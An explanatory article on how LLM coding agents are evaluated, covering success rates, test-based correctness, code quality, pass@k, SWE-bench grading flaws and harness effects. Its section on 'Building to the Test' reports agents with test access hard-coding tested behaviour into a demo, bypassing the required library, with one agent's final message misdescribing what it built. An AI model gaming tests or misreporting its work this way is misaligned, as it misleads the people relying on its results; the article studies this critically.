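# Measuring how well language models do software engineering: success rate, functional correctness and code quality

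## What success rate, functional correctness and code quality mean

Large language models are programs trained to continue text. They can write software because much of their training text is source code. Researchers measure how well they do it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Three measures are common. The success rate is the share of attempted tasks that count as completed under a stated rule. Functional correctness is whether the code behaves as required. Code quality covers properties other than current behaviour, mainly how easily people can read, review and change the code later. The same code can do well on one measure and badly on another, so a score means little unless the reader knows which measure and scoring rule produced it.

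### One request and three patches

For some years, the usual task for a language model was to complete a function that a programmer had started typing. *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with coding agents, which plan a task and then write, run and debug the code. A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools (for reading files, editing code and running commands), instructions and limits. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science research and development, lists each agent under its model's name but warns that the scores measure the harness as well as the model.

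Suppose a shop sells cloth by the metre through a website. The website's code is kept in a repository, a shared store of files with a record of every change. A customer orders −1 metres of linen, and someone files an issue, a written ticket, with the text "Reject negative quantities in the order form." An agent receives the issue and the code, produces a patch (a set of lines to add and remove), and submits it as a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes enter the project, reads the pull request and may ask for changes, close it, or merge it into the main code. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) describes pull requests as the main way changes enter modern projects, and sorts them into merged, closed without merging, and still open.

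The shop also has forty tests. A test is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For instance, one test orders 3 metres and checks the price. For the new request, the maintainer writes two more tests, which submit the form with −1 and −0.5 and check that an error message appears each time.

Three patches are meant to stop an order form from accepting negative numbers. Customers can reach the form through the desktop page, the mobile page or a "repeat my order" button. Patch A rejects every negative number, but it pastes the same check into all three places. Patch B has a single, well-named check that all three share, but it drops everything after the decimal point before checking the sign, so −0.5 becomes 0 and the order goes through. Patch C contains an equally tidy function that classifies every number correctly, but no part of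 the form calls it, so the website behaves exactly as it did before.

| Patch | Success (rule: all 42 tests pass) | Functional correctness | Code quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: works, with the check in three places | Yes (42 of 42) | Correct | Poor: each later change to the rule needs three edits |
| B: tidy, misses an edge case | No (41 of 42) | Wrong between −1 and 0 | Good |
| C: tidy, never connected | No (40 of 42) | Function correct, form unchanged | Easy to read, but unused |

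Patch A does better on tests but is less tidy. Whether Patch C is correct depends on the requirement. Its function correctly tells negative numbers from others, so a test that called the function directly would pass. But the patch does not resolve the issue, and only a test that submits the form would show this.

### Functional correctness and the tests that sample it

Whether a patch is correct depends on both its behaviour and the requirement. If the shop decided that a negative quantity should mean a return, patch A would become wrong even though its code hadn't changed. Tests check correctness for only a sample of inputs. The form can receive endlessly many, and the two new tests try two of them. Without the test for −0.5, patch B would pass every test, although its behaviour would be the same. A patch that rejected only −1 and −0.5, and accepted −2, would pass all 42 tests. *ICAE-Bench*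 (2026), in which agents build whole projects, adds a separate evaluation of engineering quality because functional tests cannot distinguish a narrowly hard-coded solution from a maintainable repository.

A grader gives a false pass when it accepts a wrong solution and a false fail when it rejects a right one. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case similar to patch B in a real project, tiktoken, a library that splits text into the units language models read. Its existing code recovers from certain irregular character codes. An agent added a new way of encoding text in chunks but left out the recovery step, and its code still passed all 18 functional checks for the task. The researchers caught the omission only because they had written another check for that convention.

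Tests are a better measure of correctness than the older method, which compared the generated text with a reference solution, because programs with different text can behave identically. For example, "quantity < 0" and "0 > quantity" are the same condition. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that programs that disagreed with the reference on some input often had higher text-similarity scores than programs equivalent to it. They counted a program as correct if it passed a set of tests, and argued that human developers judge code in much the same way. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Most papers still use "functionally correct" to mean that a program passed the tests supplied, even if those tests contain errors.

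### Grading a SWE-bench task

Each HumanEval task is to write one short function. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) instead built *SWE-bench* from issues in 12 popular open-source Python projects. They collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. In each task, the model gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests from the human pull request.

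To grade an answer, the evaluation program restores the old code, installs it, adds those hidden tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. It then consults two lists:

- Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. They check that the issue is gone.
- Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after. They check that nothing else broke.

A task counts as solved only if every test on both lists passes. A missing test counts as a failure, and a patch that will not apply, even after an automatic attempt to repair its format, scores zero. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so a single test is often the only direct evidence that the model fixed the problem. In the cloth shop example, the two new tests are fail-to-pass and the forty old ones are pass-to-pass. Patch A solves the task. Patch B passes only one of the new tests and patch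 C passes neither, so both score zero. The score depends only on test results, so patch A's three copies do not lower it.

HumanEval and the original SWE-bench are outdated as tests of current models. In the 2023 SWE-bench experiments, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, gives 97.00% for the leading system in September 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of the benchmark. OpenAI had stopped using that version in February 2026, saying it was "increasingly contaminated", meaning that material from the tasks had reached the models' training data. Scores on HumanEval had approached the maximum even earlier. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists newer benchmarks that keep the SWE-bench format and cover Java and other languages, issues with images, and requests for new features.

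### Several attempts at one task: pass@k

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce working code on one attempt and broken code on the next. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. The obvious way to estimate it is to make k attempts and see, but the result varies a great deal from one trial to the next. Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number n of attempts per problem (200 in their case), counted the c that passed, and worked out how often a random choice of k from those n would contain a success. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n−c,k) of them contain only failures. Hence, for one problem,

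$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems.

If three of ten attempts at the order form pass, the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 30%, for k = 1. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible selections contain only failures, so the result is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Chen and colleagues show that the estimate is biased if we instead treat 30% as the true chance of success and compute 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives about 83%.

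The choice of k changes what pass@k measures. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. With a hundred attempts, a problem counts as solved if any answer passes, but a user would still have to find that answer, normally without the tests that identify it. Codex-S, a further-trained version, produced at least one passing answer in a hundred for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers selected only the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability, the figure fell to 44.5%. Pass@1 is usually the relevant score for a maintainer, who doesn't want to review a hundred pull requests for the same change.

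### Code quality as a forecast of cost

Next year the shop may set a minimum order of 0.2 metres. A programmer could make that change with one edit if the check were shared, but patch A requires three, and missing one of the copies would leave a fault. No test run today can detect that fault, because it doesn't exist yet and never will if the shop keeps its current rule. Quality in this sense means how easy and safe the code will be to change later, which people can only estimate from signs in the present.

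Some signs of code quality come from static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it and flag duplicated lines, breaches of style rules or heavy branching. Others come from reviewers, who read the patch and say whether they would want to maintain it. A warning doesn't prove that code will be hard to maintain, just as a passed test doesn't prove that it is correct, and the warning is probably weaker evidence. Kadam calls every metric of this kind a proxy whose validity researchers have questioned with evidence. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) say the same of the measures in *CodeAssay*, their benchmark of 185 Python tasks, and point out that a count of branches measures branching rather than maintainability.

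Some standards of code quality also depend on the project. He and colleagues asked an agent to extend Jinja, a library for generating web pages. The patch passed 171 functional checks and included new tests and updated documentation. However, it lacked an entry in the project's list of changes, which Jinja's contribution guide requires but the task description did not mention. Users of the library would not notice the omission, but a maintainer would have to write the entry or send the patch back.

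The word "quality" also has broader meanings, which makes papers harder to compare. The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 divides product quality into nine characteristics, including functional suitability. Kadam starts from this standard but treats correctness as a control, separate from maintainability, efficiency and security, and never combines the four into one score. Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, list functional correctness among the quality outcomes. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) uses "agent quality" to mean the share of tasks solved and the amount of text the model processed while working on them, and does not inspect the code. Asking whether working code is also good requires the narrow sense of quality, which excludes the code's present behaviour.

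### Conditional and joint scores

An evaluator can combine verdicts on function and quality in two ways. A conditional score measures quality only among the solutions that work. A joint score is the share of all tasks whose solution works and also meets the quality standard. If the quality verdict is yes or no, the joint score equals the success rate multiplied by the conditional score.

Suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks. Model A solves 20, and 18 of those solutions are clean, so its conditional score is 90% (18/20) and its joint score is 18% (18/100). Model B solves 60, and 30 of those solutions are clean, so its conditional score is 50% and its joint score is 30%. Model A therefore ranks higher on the conditional score, while Model B ranks higher on the joint score. The conditional score is more useful to someone who already has a working patch and wants to know how much tidying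 it needs. The joint score is more useful to a manager choosing a model for the next hundred tasks, though a team might still prefer Model A if every messy patch causes it serious problems.

Conditional scores are also hard to compare because models are scored on different tasks. Suppose the prolific model solved the same 20 tasks as the cautious one, and also wrote 18 of those solutions cleanly. Then only 12 of its other 40 solutions were clean, and its 50% may reflect harder tasks rather than careless work. CodeAssay, by Siddeeq and colleagues, has this problem because it analyses quality only for solutions that pass, and its 14 combinations of model and prompt solved between 139 and 183 of the 185 tasks. It therefore compares the models only on the 120 tasks that every combination solved. That makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the other 65 tasks, where the models are more likely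 to differ.

A third option is to score the quality of everything a model produces, whether or not it works. Kadam recommends reporting this unconditional figure beside the conditional one, because a degenerate program can look simple or secure. For example, an empty patch triggers no warnings, and Patch C, which changes nothing for the customer, would score very well. A joint score gives neither patch any credit, but it requires a pass mark for quality, and the score depends on where that mark is set.

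A joint score of this type, reported by He and colleagues, counts a task as successful if the patch passes all functional tests and every applicable check of the project's norms. When they gave agents a prepared guide to those norms, functional success rose by 5.79 to 9.09 percentage points across three models, but joint success rose by only 0.83 to 4.96 points. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the contrast is suggestive at most.

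### Different quantities under the name "success rate"

If one agent had written all three patches, four different figures could describe its success rate. It submitted an answer every time (100%), but only one answer in three passed all the tests (33%). Of the 126 individual test results, 123 were passes (97.6%). If the maintainer sends patch A back to have its copies removed, the project merges none of the patches (0%). Published work reports success figures of all these kinds, so two papers that seem to contradict each other may agree on every fact.

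The weakest rule for success is to count a task as solved whenever the model submits an answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an analysis of 1,750 agent runs in which one model submitted an answer in every trial, but an outside check found that it had solved only 44% of the tasks. The analysis covered four models and 50 tasks, so this result is an example, not an estimate for agents in general.

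The difference between counting whole tasks and counting individual tests is easier to miss. *SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026) defines "Task Success Rate" as the share of tasks that pass every test, and "Test Pass Rate" as the share of individual test cases passed. Elsewhere, "test pass rate" often means the share of tasks whose code passes every test, which is the stricter measure. *Benchmarking the Titans* (Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad, 2026) uses "Success Rate" for the share of assertions passed, where an assertion is one comparison inside a test. On its 85 C# tasks, GPT-4 scores 96.37% by that measure. GPT-4 failed at least one assertion in each of six tasks, so its score falls to 79/85, or 92.9%, if a task must pass every test to count. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score falls from 98.53% to 97.6%. Gemini's lead over GPT-4 is therefore about two points when counting assertions and almost five when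 counting whole tasks.

Partial credit can still be useful. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) reports the share of fail-to-pass tests that a patch repairs, alongside the all-or-nothing verdict. A patch that fixes seven of ten such tests scores 0.70, but the task remains unsolved. This measure is more informative than the share of all tests passed because it excludes old tests that pass anyway. Patch C, for example, drops from 95% to zero. Chen and colleagues avoided using the share of tests passed on another benchmark, APPS, noting that its creators had reported it only to reduce noise in very low scores. In *FrontierCS 2*, which compares agents with a human reference, an agent can score higher without passing or pass without scoring higher.

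"Acceptance" also has more than one meaning. In *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a benchmark for the parts of an application that users see, a core task is accepted when it meets every mandatory criterion and at least 80% of all its criteria, without a maintainer's involvement. Studies of real pull requests count merges instead. PR Arena, a public dashboard that the programmer Simon Willison describes on his weblog, plots a "success rate" for each agent's pull requests, and *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects had merged 71.48% of 33,596 pull requests from agents.

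Whether a patch is merged depends on the project and the timing as well as the code, so good code can be rejected. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 pull requests that offered fixes. Among those closed without merging, 22.1% failed because another pull request had already resolved the issue, more than the 18.1% that failed tests. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that acceptance of agents' performance fixes also varied with a repository's history. Repositories that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Some of that difference may reflect better patches in the repositories with higher merge rates. Even so, an agent's merge rates are hard to compare unless they come from similar repositories.

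## Deciding what counts as a completed task

A success rate is close to what a user wants to know, which is how likely the agent is to complete a given task. But the rate depends on the rule for "done", and it doesn't show why tasks failed. In the cloth shop example, patch B needs a one-line correction and patch C still has to be connected to the form, but each counts as one failure.

The evaluator decides most of what counts as a completed task before grading any code. This includes choosing what to ask for, what the agent must submit, how many attempts it gets, how much it may spend and what it may see while it works.

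### The request and the deliverable

A precise request makes grading easier because a failure is unlikely to come from a misunderstanding. SWE-bench Verified uses precise requests. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that the benchmark's clearly written issues and unambiguous solutions make it a biased sample of the work most engineers do. A vaguer request is more realistic, but the score then also depends on how well the agent guesses what the requester meant.

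Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark with vaguer requests, drawn from companies' private code. In one task, a billing service is issuing every invoice without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, others rely on an outside tax service, and others collect no tax. Exempt customers never pay any. If the tax service rejects an address, the program must report the problem and still issue the invoice. The agent has to work out from the code where to implement these rules.

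To keep such tasks fair, Specific Labs lets the grader require only behaviour that is stated in the request or that the agent could reasonably discover. Suppose a hidden test for the cloth shop checked for the exact message "Please enter a positive length". A patch that displayed "Quantity must be above zero" would fail, although it met the requirements in the issue. The test would be fair if the shop's style guide specified the expected message and the agent could read the guide.

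The deliverable also affects what the grader can check. A library, meaning code for other programs to import, is harder to grade than a patch because the grader needs a program that uses it. If the agent writes that program too, it may pass the tests without relying on the library.

### Attempts and budgets

Running each task once takes the least compute and resembles ordinary use, but luck affects the result. Specific Labs ran each agent eight times on every task and averaged the results. The average still measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but with less noise. Counting a task as solved if any of the eight attempts succeeds would instead give pass@8, and an evaluator interested in reliability could require all eight to succeed.

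These rules can produce very different figures. If an agent has a 60% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts and a 1.7% chance of succeeding all eight times. The 1.7% is the relevant figure for a team that runs the same job unattended every night.

Limits on time and money keep an evaluation affordable and stop an agent from winning just by spending a hundred times as much as its rivals. But an agent that runs out of time counts as having failed, so under a tight limit the success rate partly measures speed. A generous limit can make an expensive agent look better than it would be in normal use.

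It helps to report the success rate together with the cost per completed task, which is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. An agent that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $4 per completed task. One that costs $3 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time completes more tasks, but at $5 each. This calculation leaves out the time people spend finding out which attempts failed, which may cost more than the agent.

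### Letting the agent run the tests

The evaluator must also decide whether the agent may run the grading tests while it works. Access seems reasonable because programmers can usually run their project's tests, and a failed test shows the agent what to fix. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) studied how access changes what agents deliver.

The agents had to rebuild a table component from Fluent UI, Microsoft's library of parts for web pages. The original is written for React, a framework for building web interfaces, and the new version had to use another framework, Angular. Users of the table can select rows, sort them, resize columns and move between cells with the keyboard. The instructions asked for a reusable library of separate components and ruled out "monolithic demos". The original code served as the specification, so an agent could settle any doubt about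 the required behaviour by reading it.

The researchers had 222 tests that operate the table in a web browser, all of which the original passes. A library can't appear in a browser by itself, so the tests run on a demo, a small application that displays the table. They gave the task to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, using two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model made three runs under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total:

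- No access: the agent could not run the tests, and stopped when it believed the work was complete and correct.
- Access with a warning: the agent could run the tests and see each one's name and result, but not its code. The instructions told it to use them "as a development aid, not as the goal".
- Access without the warning: the instructions told the agent to stop when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

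The test score cannot show whether the demo uses the library or contains its own copy of the behaviour. The researchers therefore audited the code to see if the demo called the library for selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. They counted a function as bypassed if the demo did the work itself.

| Model | Access to the tests | Tests passed in each run (of 222) | Runs that bypassed the library for at least one function |
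|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | With warning | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

Without the tests, the agents wrote real but unfinished libraries, which failed between 33 and 74 tests per run. The agents had checked their work with unit tests, which called individual pieces of code but did not try the table in a browser as a user would. An agent considered a fuller browser test in only one of the six runs. It decided that its unit tests covered the logic, and its library failed 33 of the browser tests.

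With access, 11 of the 12 runs passed at least 221 tests, but seven of them put some of the tested behaviour directly into the demo. The demos in those seven runs bypassed the library for 20 functions. For 12 of these, the library contained a version that the demo never called, and for the other eight it had no working version. One GPT-5.5 run delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, although the agent's final message listed "standalone table primitives" among what it had built. In another run, the agent wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

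To confirm the audit, the researchers replaced the code responsible for a function in the delivered library with code that did nothing, then reran the tests. When they disabled resizing in one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the library's resizing code had contributed nothing to the score. The same change to a Claude library that the demo did use made 12 of the 29 tests fail. Disabling any of the 12 unused functions left the results unchanged, while tests failed in all three comparison cases where the demo relied on the library. Like patch C, the unused functions were never called, but here the agent had also written a working copy elsewhere.

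All three Claude runs without access to the tests included the file needed to publish the library and 10 or 11 files of their own tests. None of the six Claude runs with access included either, even the runs that kept the library in use.

Ma and colleagues studied one task in one harness, so they show that this can happen but leave open how often it does. Claude also worked longer with the tests (65 to 221 minutes) than without them (17 to 27 minutes), so some of the improvement in scores may come from the extra time. The tests also gave agents a reason to build a demo, which is where the misplaced code ended up. The researchers reply that developers normally build such a library alongside a demo, and that the instructions required a reusable library in every condition.

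One GPT-5.5 run had access to the test suite but never ran it. It finished in about nine minutes with a genuine library that passed 161 tests, much like the runs without access. This suggests that the problem comes from working towards the test results rather than from having access to them, but it is only one run.

An evaluator could avoid the problem by testing the library in an application that the agent did not write. The researchers did this for the six runs without access, which had supplied no demo. It took a lot of work because the libraries had different designs and each needed its own application. It also introduced an error when one application supplied navigation behaviour that the library lacked, which raised the score from 148 to 170 until the researchers noticed and removed that behaviour.

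### All-or-nothing and partial credit

If a run must pass all 222 tests to count as complete, eight of the 12 runs with access succeeded and none of the six without access did, although those six passed 76% of the tests on average. If the demo must also use the library for all four functions, only four of the 12 runs with access succeeded, all of them by Claude. Changing the rule can have an even larger effect. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of issues, but none of the patches reviewed by hand was ready to merge.

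An all-or-nothing rule suits someone who wants to use the result without repairing it. It also prevents an agent from earning credit for the easy parts of every task while finishing none. But it counts the three runs that passed 221 tests as failures, just like the run that passed 148. Partial credit distinguishes them, and is particularly useful when tasks are so large that almost every attempt fails.

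Partial credit requires weights, and counting passed tests weights each function by how many tests it happens to have. The table component has 62 tests for selection and 28 for sorting, so an agent earns more than twice as much credit for selection, though users may well care about both equally. An evaluator could give each function the same weight, but would have to defend that choice too, because some faults are more serious than others. In the billing task, for example, a missing tax registration number and a wrong tax rate are not equally serious.

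### The harness is part of the result

Every success rate measures a model and its harness together. Vals AI, which publishes benchmark results for language models, says this makes SWE-bench scores harder to compare because AI companies use different methods to report them.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, from July 2026, tests the effect of the harness by running 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source harness, with the same model on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The share of tasks solved fluctuated without a statistically significant improvement, and some early releases did better than later ones. Later releases also used nearly twice as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and providers charge for, which at a constant success rate means nearly twice as many tokens per completed task.

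Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a modest improvement, since each task is worth two percentage points. Releases with many new features tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.438) but used more tokens. Changes to the code that communicates with the model or manages the text it sees were most often associated with worse results. These correlations come from 35 releases of one harness, so they suggest possible causes but don't establish them.

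The Qwen Code project's automatic checks missed every specific decline that the researchers documented. Those checks can confirm that a tool runs, but a working tool can still return text that makes the model take more steps or succeed less often. Catching such declines would require running the whole agent on a set of tasks before each release, which the researchers suggest is probably too expensive to do routinely. The five harnesses in the study also averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and some updates install automatically. An evaluator who runs half the tasks on Monday and half on Friday could therefore be testing two different agents, unless they use the same harness version throughout.

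An evaluator can compare models by running them all in the same harness. SWE-bench does this on one of its leaderboards, where its maintainers make general fixes to a minimal harness but avoid tuning it for higher scores. A shared harness makes it easier to attribute differences in scores to the models, although a model may do worse in it than in the harness its developer designed for it. Real-SWE instead runs most models in their developers' own harnesses, because companies use them that way. Its scores are more relevant to a buyer, but they seldom show whether a difference comes from the model or the harness.

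### OpenAI's measurements of real work

Benchmark tasks come with a grader, but everyday requests usually don't, so the evaluator has to decide afterwards whether the agent succeeded. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged the outcomes of tasks that the company's researchers had given to coding agents, and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcomes were unclear.

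Leaving out uncertain cases can change the success rate substantially. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 30 clearly failed and 30 were uncertain, the success rate is 57% without the uncertain cases, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The rule on human help is just as important. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention, so fewer than half would count as successes if the agent had to work alone.

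OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026) but subtitled "The jagged frontier", counts tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It also reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users.

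OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the rise in success rate over time may not be due only to better agents. For example, if agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks, an even mix would give an overall rate of 52%. With four monitoring tasks for every serving task, the rate would be 68%, even if no agent had improved. A change in tasks can also hide real progress, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks.

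Anthropic has used other rules. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, counts a session as successful if the person achieved their aim and there was verifiable evidence, such as passing tests or committed work (changes saved to the project's history). A session can qualify however much the person guided Claude. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic also estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. That figure is a share of all work, weighted by human working time, whereas OpenAI's 46% is a share of delegated tasks, so comparing the two would not reveal which company has the better agents.

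Figures based on real work have the advantage of covering tasks that somebody needed done, but they do not necessarily measure whether the work was done well. The Rundown AI reports that, in interviews, OpenAI's researchers still complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgement.

### Real-SWE and its ten tasks

Real-SWE is designed to combine the realism of company work with the controlled conditions of a benchmark. Each task comes from production code that Specific Labs licensed from a company, so models could not have learned the code or the solution from public sources. Some tasks require changes across several services or information from business tools such as Slack. A run counts as resolved if the grader confirms the required behaviour.

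Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code had the highest score in September 2026, at 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI at 33.8%. The lowest of the eight combinations, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI, scored 16.2%. The leading system on SWE-bench Verified reached 97%, but the 58-point gap between that score and Fable 5.1's is not necessarily due to privacy alone, since the tasks also differ in difficulty. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* has the same limitation, although its public and private tasks belong to one benchmark. Among models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the private commercial ones, while GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. The scores may have been lower on the private tasks because the code was unfamiliar or because it was harder.

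Real-SWE's main weakness is that it has only ten tasks. Each combination attempted every task eight times, for 80 runs in total, and Fable 5.1 succeeded in 31 runs to GPT-6 Astra's 27. If all 80 runs were independent, the standard error of the top score (its typical sampling error) would be about five percentage points ($\sqrt{0.39 \times 0.61/80}$). But runs on the same task tend to have the same outcome. In the extreme case where an agent either always solves a task or never does, the repeats add no information, and the standard error rises to about 15 points ($\sqrt{0.39 \times 0.61/10}$). Comparing combinations is somewhat more reliable than taking each score on its own, because they all faced the same ten tasks, but a lead of four runs is still too small to show which agent would do better on another company's code.

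## Testing function and security, and checking the tests

Running more tasks would reduce the sampling error in a score like Real-SWE's, but it would not correct errors caused by faulty tests. The tests in SWE-bench Verified accept enough wrong patches (false passes) and reject enough right ones (false fails) to affect which agent comes first.

### How tests misjudge a patch

SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, lets users switch off the automatic evaluation of expressions. One SWE-bench issue reports that creating the point (1, 2) with evaluation off fails with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted." A safety check raises this error because, with evaluation off, the function that extracts a number's imaginary part always returns something Python counts as true. The human fix tests explicitly whether the imaginary part is zero. CodeStory, a coding agent, instead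 skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. Its patch passed the benchmark's tests because (1, 2) now works, but it also allows points with imaginary coordinates. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, exposed the fault with a test that creates such a point and expects an error.

One example of a false fail comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of a program. One issue was a request for the diagrams to show type hints, the notes in code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The human fix added a helper function called get_annotation, which the hidden tests import by name even though the issue never mentions it. A patch that organises the code differently can draw the right diagrams and still fail, because the test file crashes when it loads.

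The Pylint case comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which calls such tests narrow. It calls tests wide if they check behaviour that the task description leaves out. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three issues, but the benchmark's description covers only one. Models often fix that one correctly but fail the tests for the other two.

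Both kinds of error arise because developers write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular fix. They have little reason to test for mistakes that their fix doesn't contain, or to allow for other ways of writing it.

### Finding false passes with stronger tests

In 2023, Liu, Xia and colleagues published EvalPlus, an early study of weak tests. They expanded the test suites of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems, to as many as 80 times their original size. They used language models to generate new inputs and also altered existing ones. The larger suites showed that the original tests were too weak to establish that a program was correct.

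Whole projects are harder to test automatically because the tests may need a database or particular programs installed. Wang, Pradel and Liu tried two existing test generators on 133 SWE-bench patches, and neither detected any difference in behaviour between an agent's patch and the human-written one.

They began with an easier check, running the tests that the projects already had. SWE-bench grades a patch only with the test files that the human pull request changed, so a patch can pass and still break something that another test file covers. When the researchers ran every available test file on the passing patches of three agents, an average of 7.8% failed a test that the human fix passed. Success rates fell by an average of 4.5 percentage points, and CodeStory's fell from 62.2% to 57.0%. These figures exclude failures that concerned only coding conventions, such as trailing spaces.

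They then built PatchDiff, which gives a language model both patches and has it write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. Since different behaviour isn't always wrong, the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four right, and couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issues did not specify the correct behaviour. One undecided patch was for Matplotlib, a plotting library that crashed when users tried to save certain figures. The issue specified only that saving should work. With the agent's patch it does, but the reloaded figure has lost its canvas, the object it is drawn on, whereas the human patch keeps the canvas accessible.

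Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate from this sample that 11% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' success rates by 6.4 percentage points (their abstract gives 6.2). The estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong, so the true share could be considerably higher. Half of the 22 wrong patches passed even when all the project's own tests ran.

The program that reads the test results can also introduce errors. SWE-bench extracts the name and outcome of each test from a log, and in some tasks it recorded a comment such as "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found such errors in 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. Fixing the program exposed 79 patches that had wrongly passed, and extra tests written by a language model exposed 92. In one task, a curve-fitting function has to handle missing data in x and y. The original test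 removed values from both, but the new test removed them only from x, which made one agent's patch stop with an error. The corrections changed the rank of 24.4% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for gaps in the tests more systematically. A language model first writes tests for code that the human fix affects but the existing tests never run. It then writes deliberately wrong patches that pass every test so far, and adds tests that reject them. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the code must give a database password to another program as text. The original test used only text passwords, so 25 patches passed without converting other values, such as whole numbers, to text.

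The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%) from the top 30 agents that had previously passed, lowering the agents' success rates by an average of 14.6 points. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 whose new tests caused false fails because they depended on details of the human fix. They corrected these tests before reporting the 19.8%. Leaving those 53 tasks out of the regrading instead gives 1,683 rejections, or 15.2%. Both figures exceed the 11% that Wang, Pradel and Liu estimated. This may be partly because the agents were different and the tests stronger, but SWE-ABS may also have rejected patches for behaviour that the issue left open.

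### Over-specific tests and OpenAI's decision

False fails, where tests reject a correct patch, are harder to prove. If a patch known to be wrong passes, the test is too weak, but a patch that fails may simply be wrong. OpenAI therefore relied on expert reviewers. When it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

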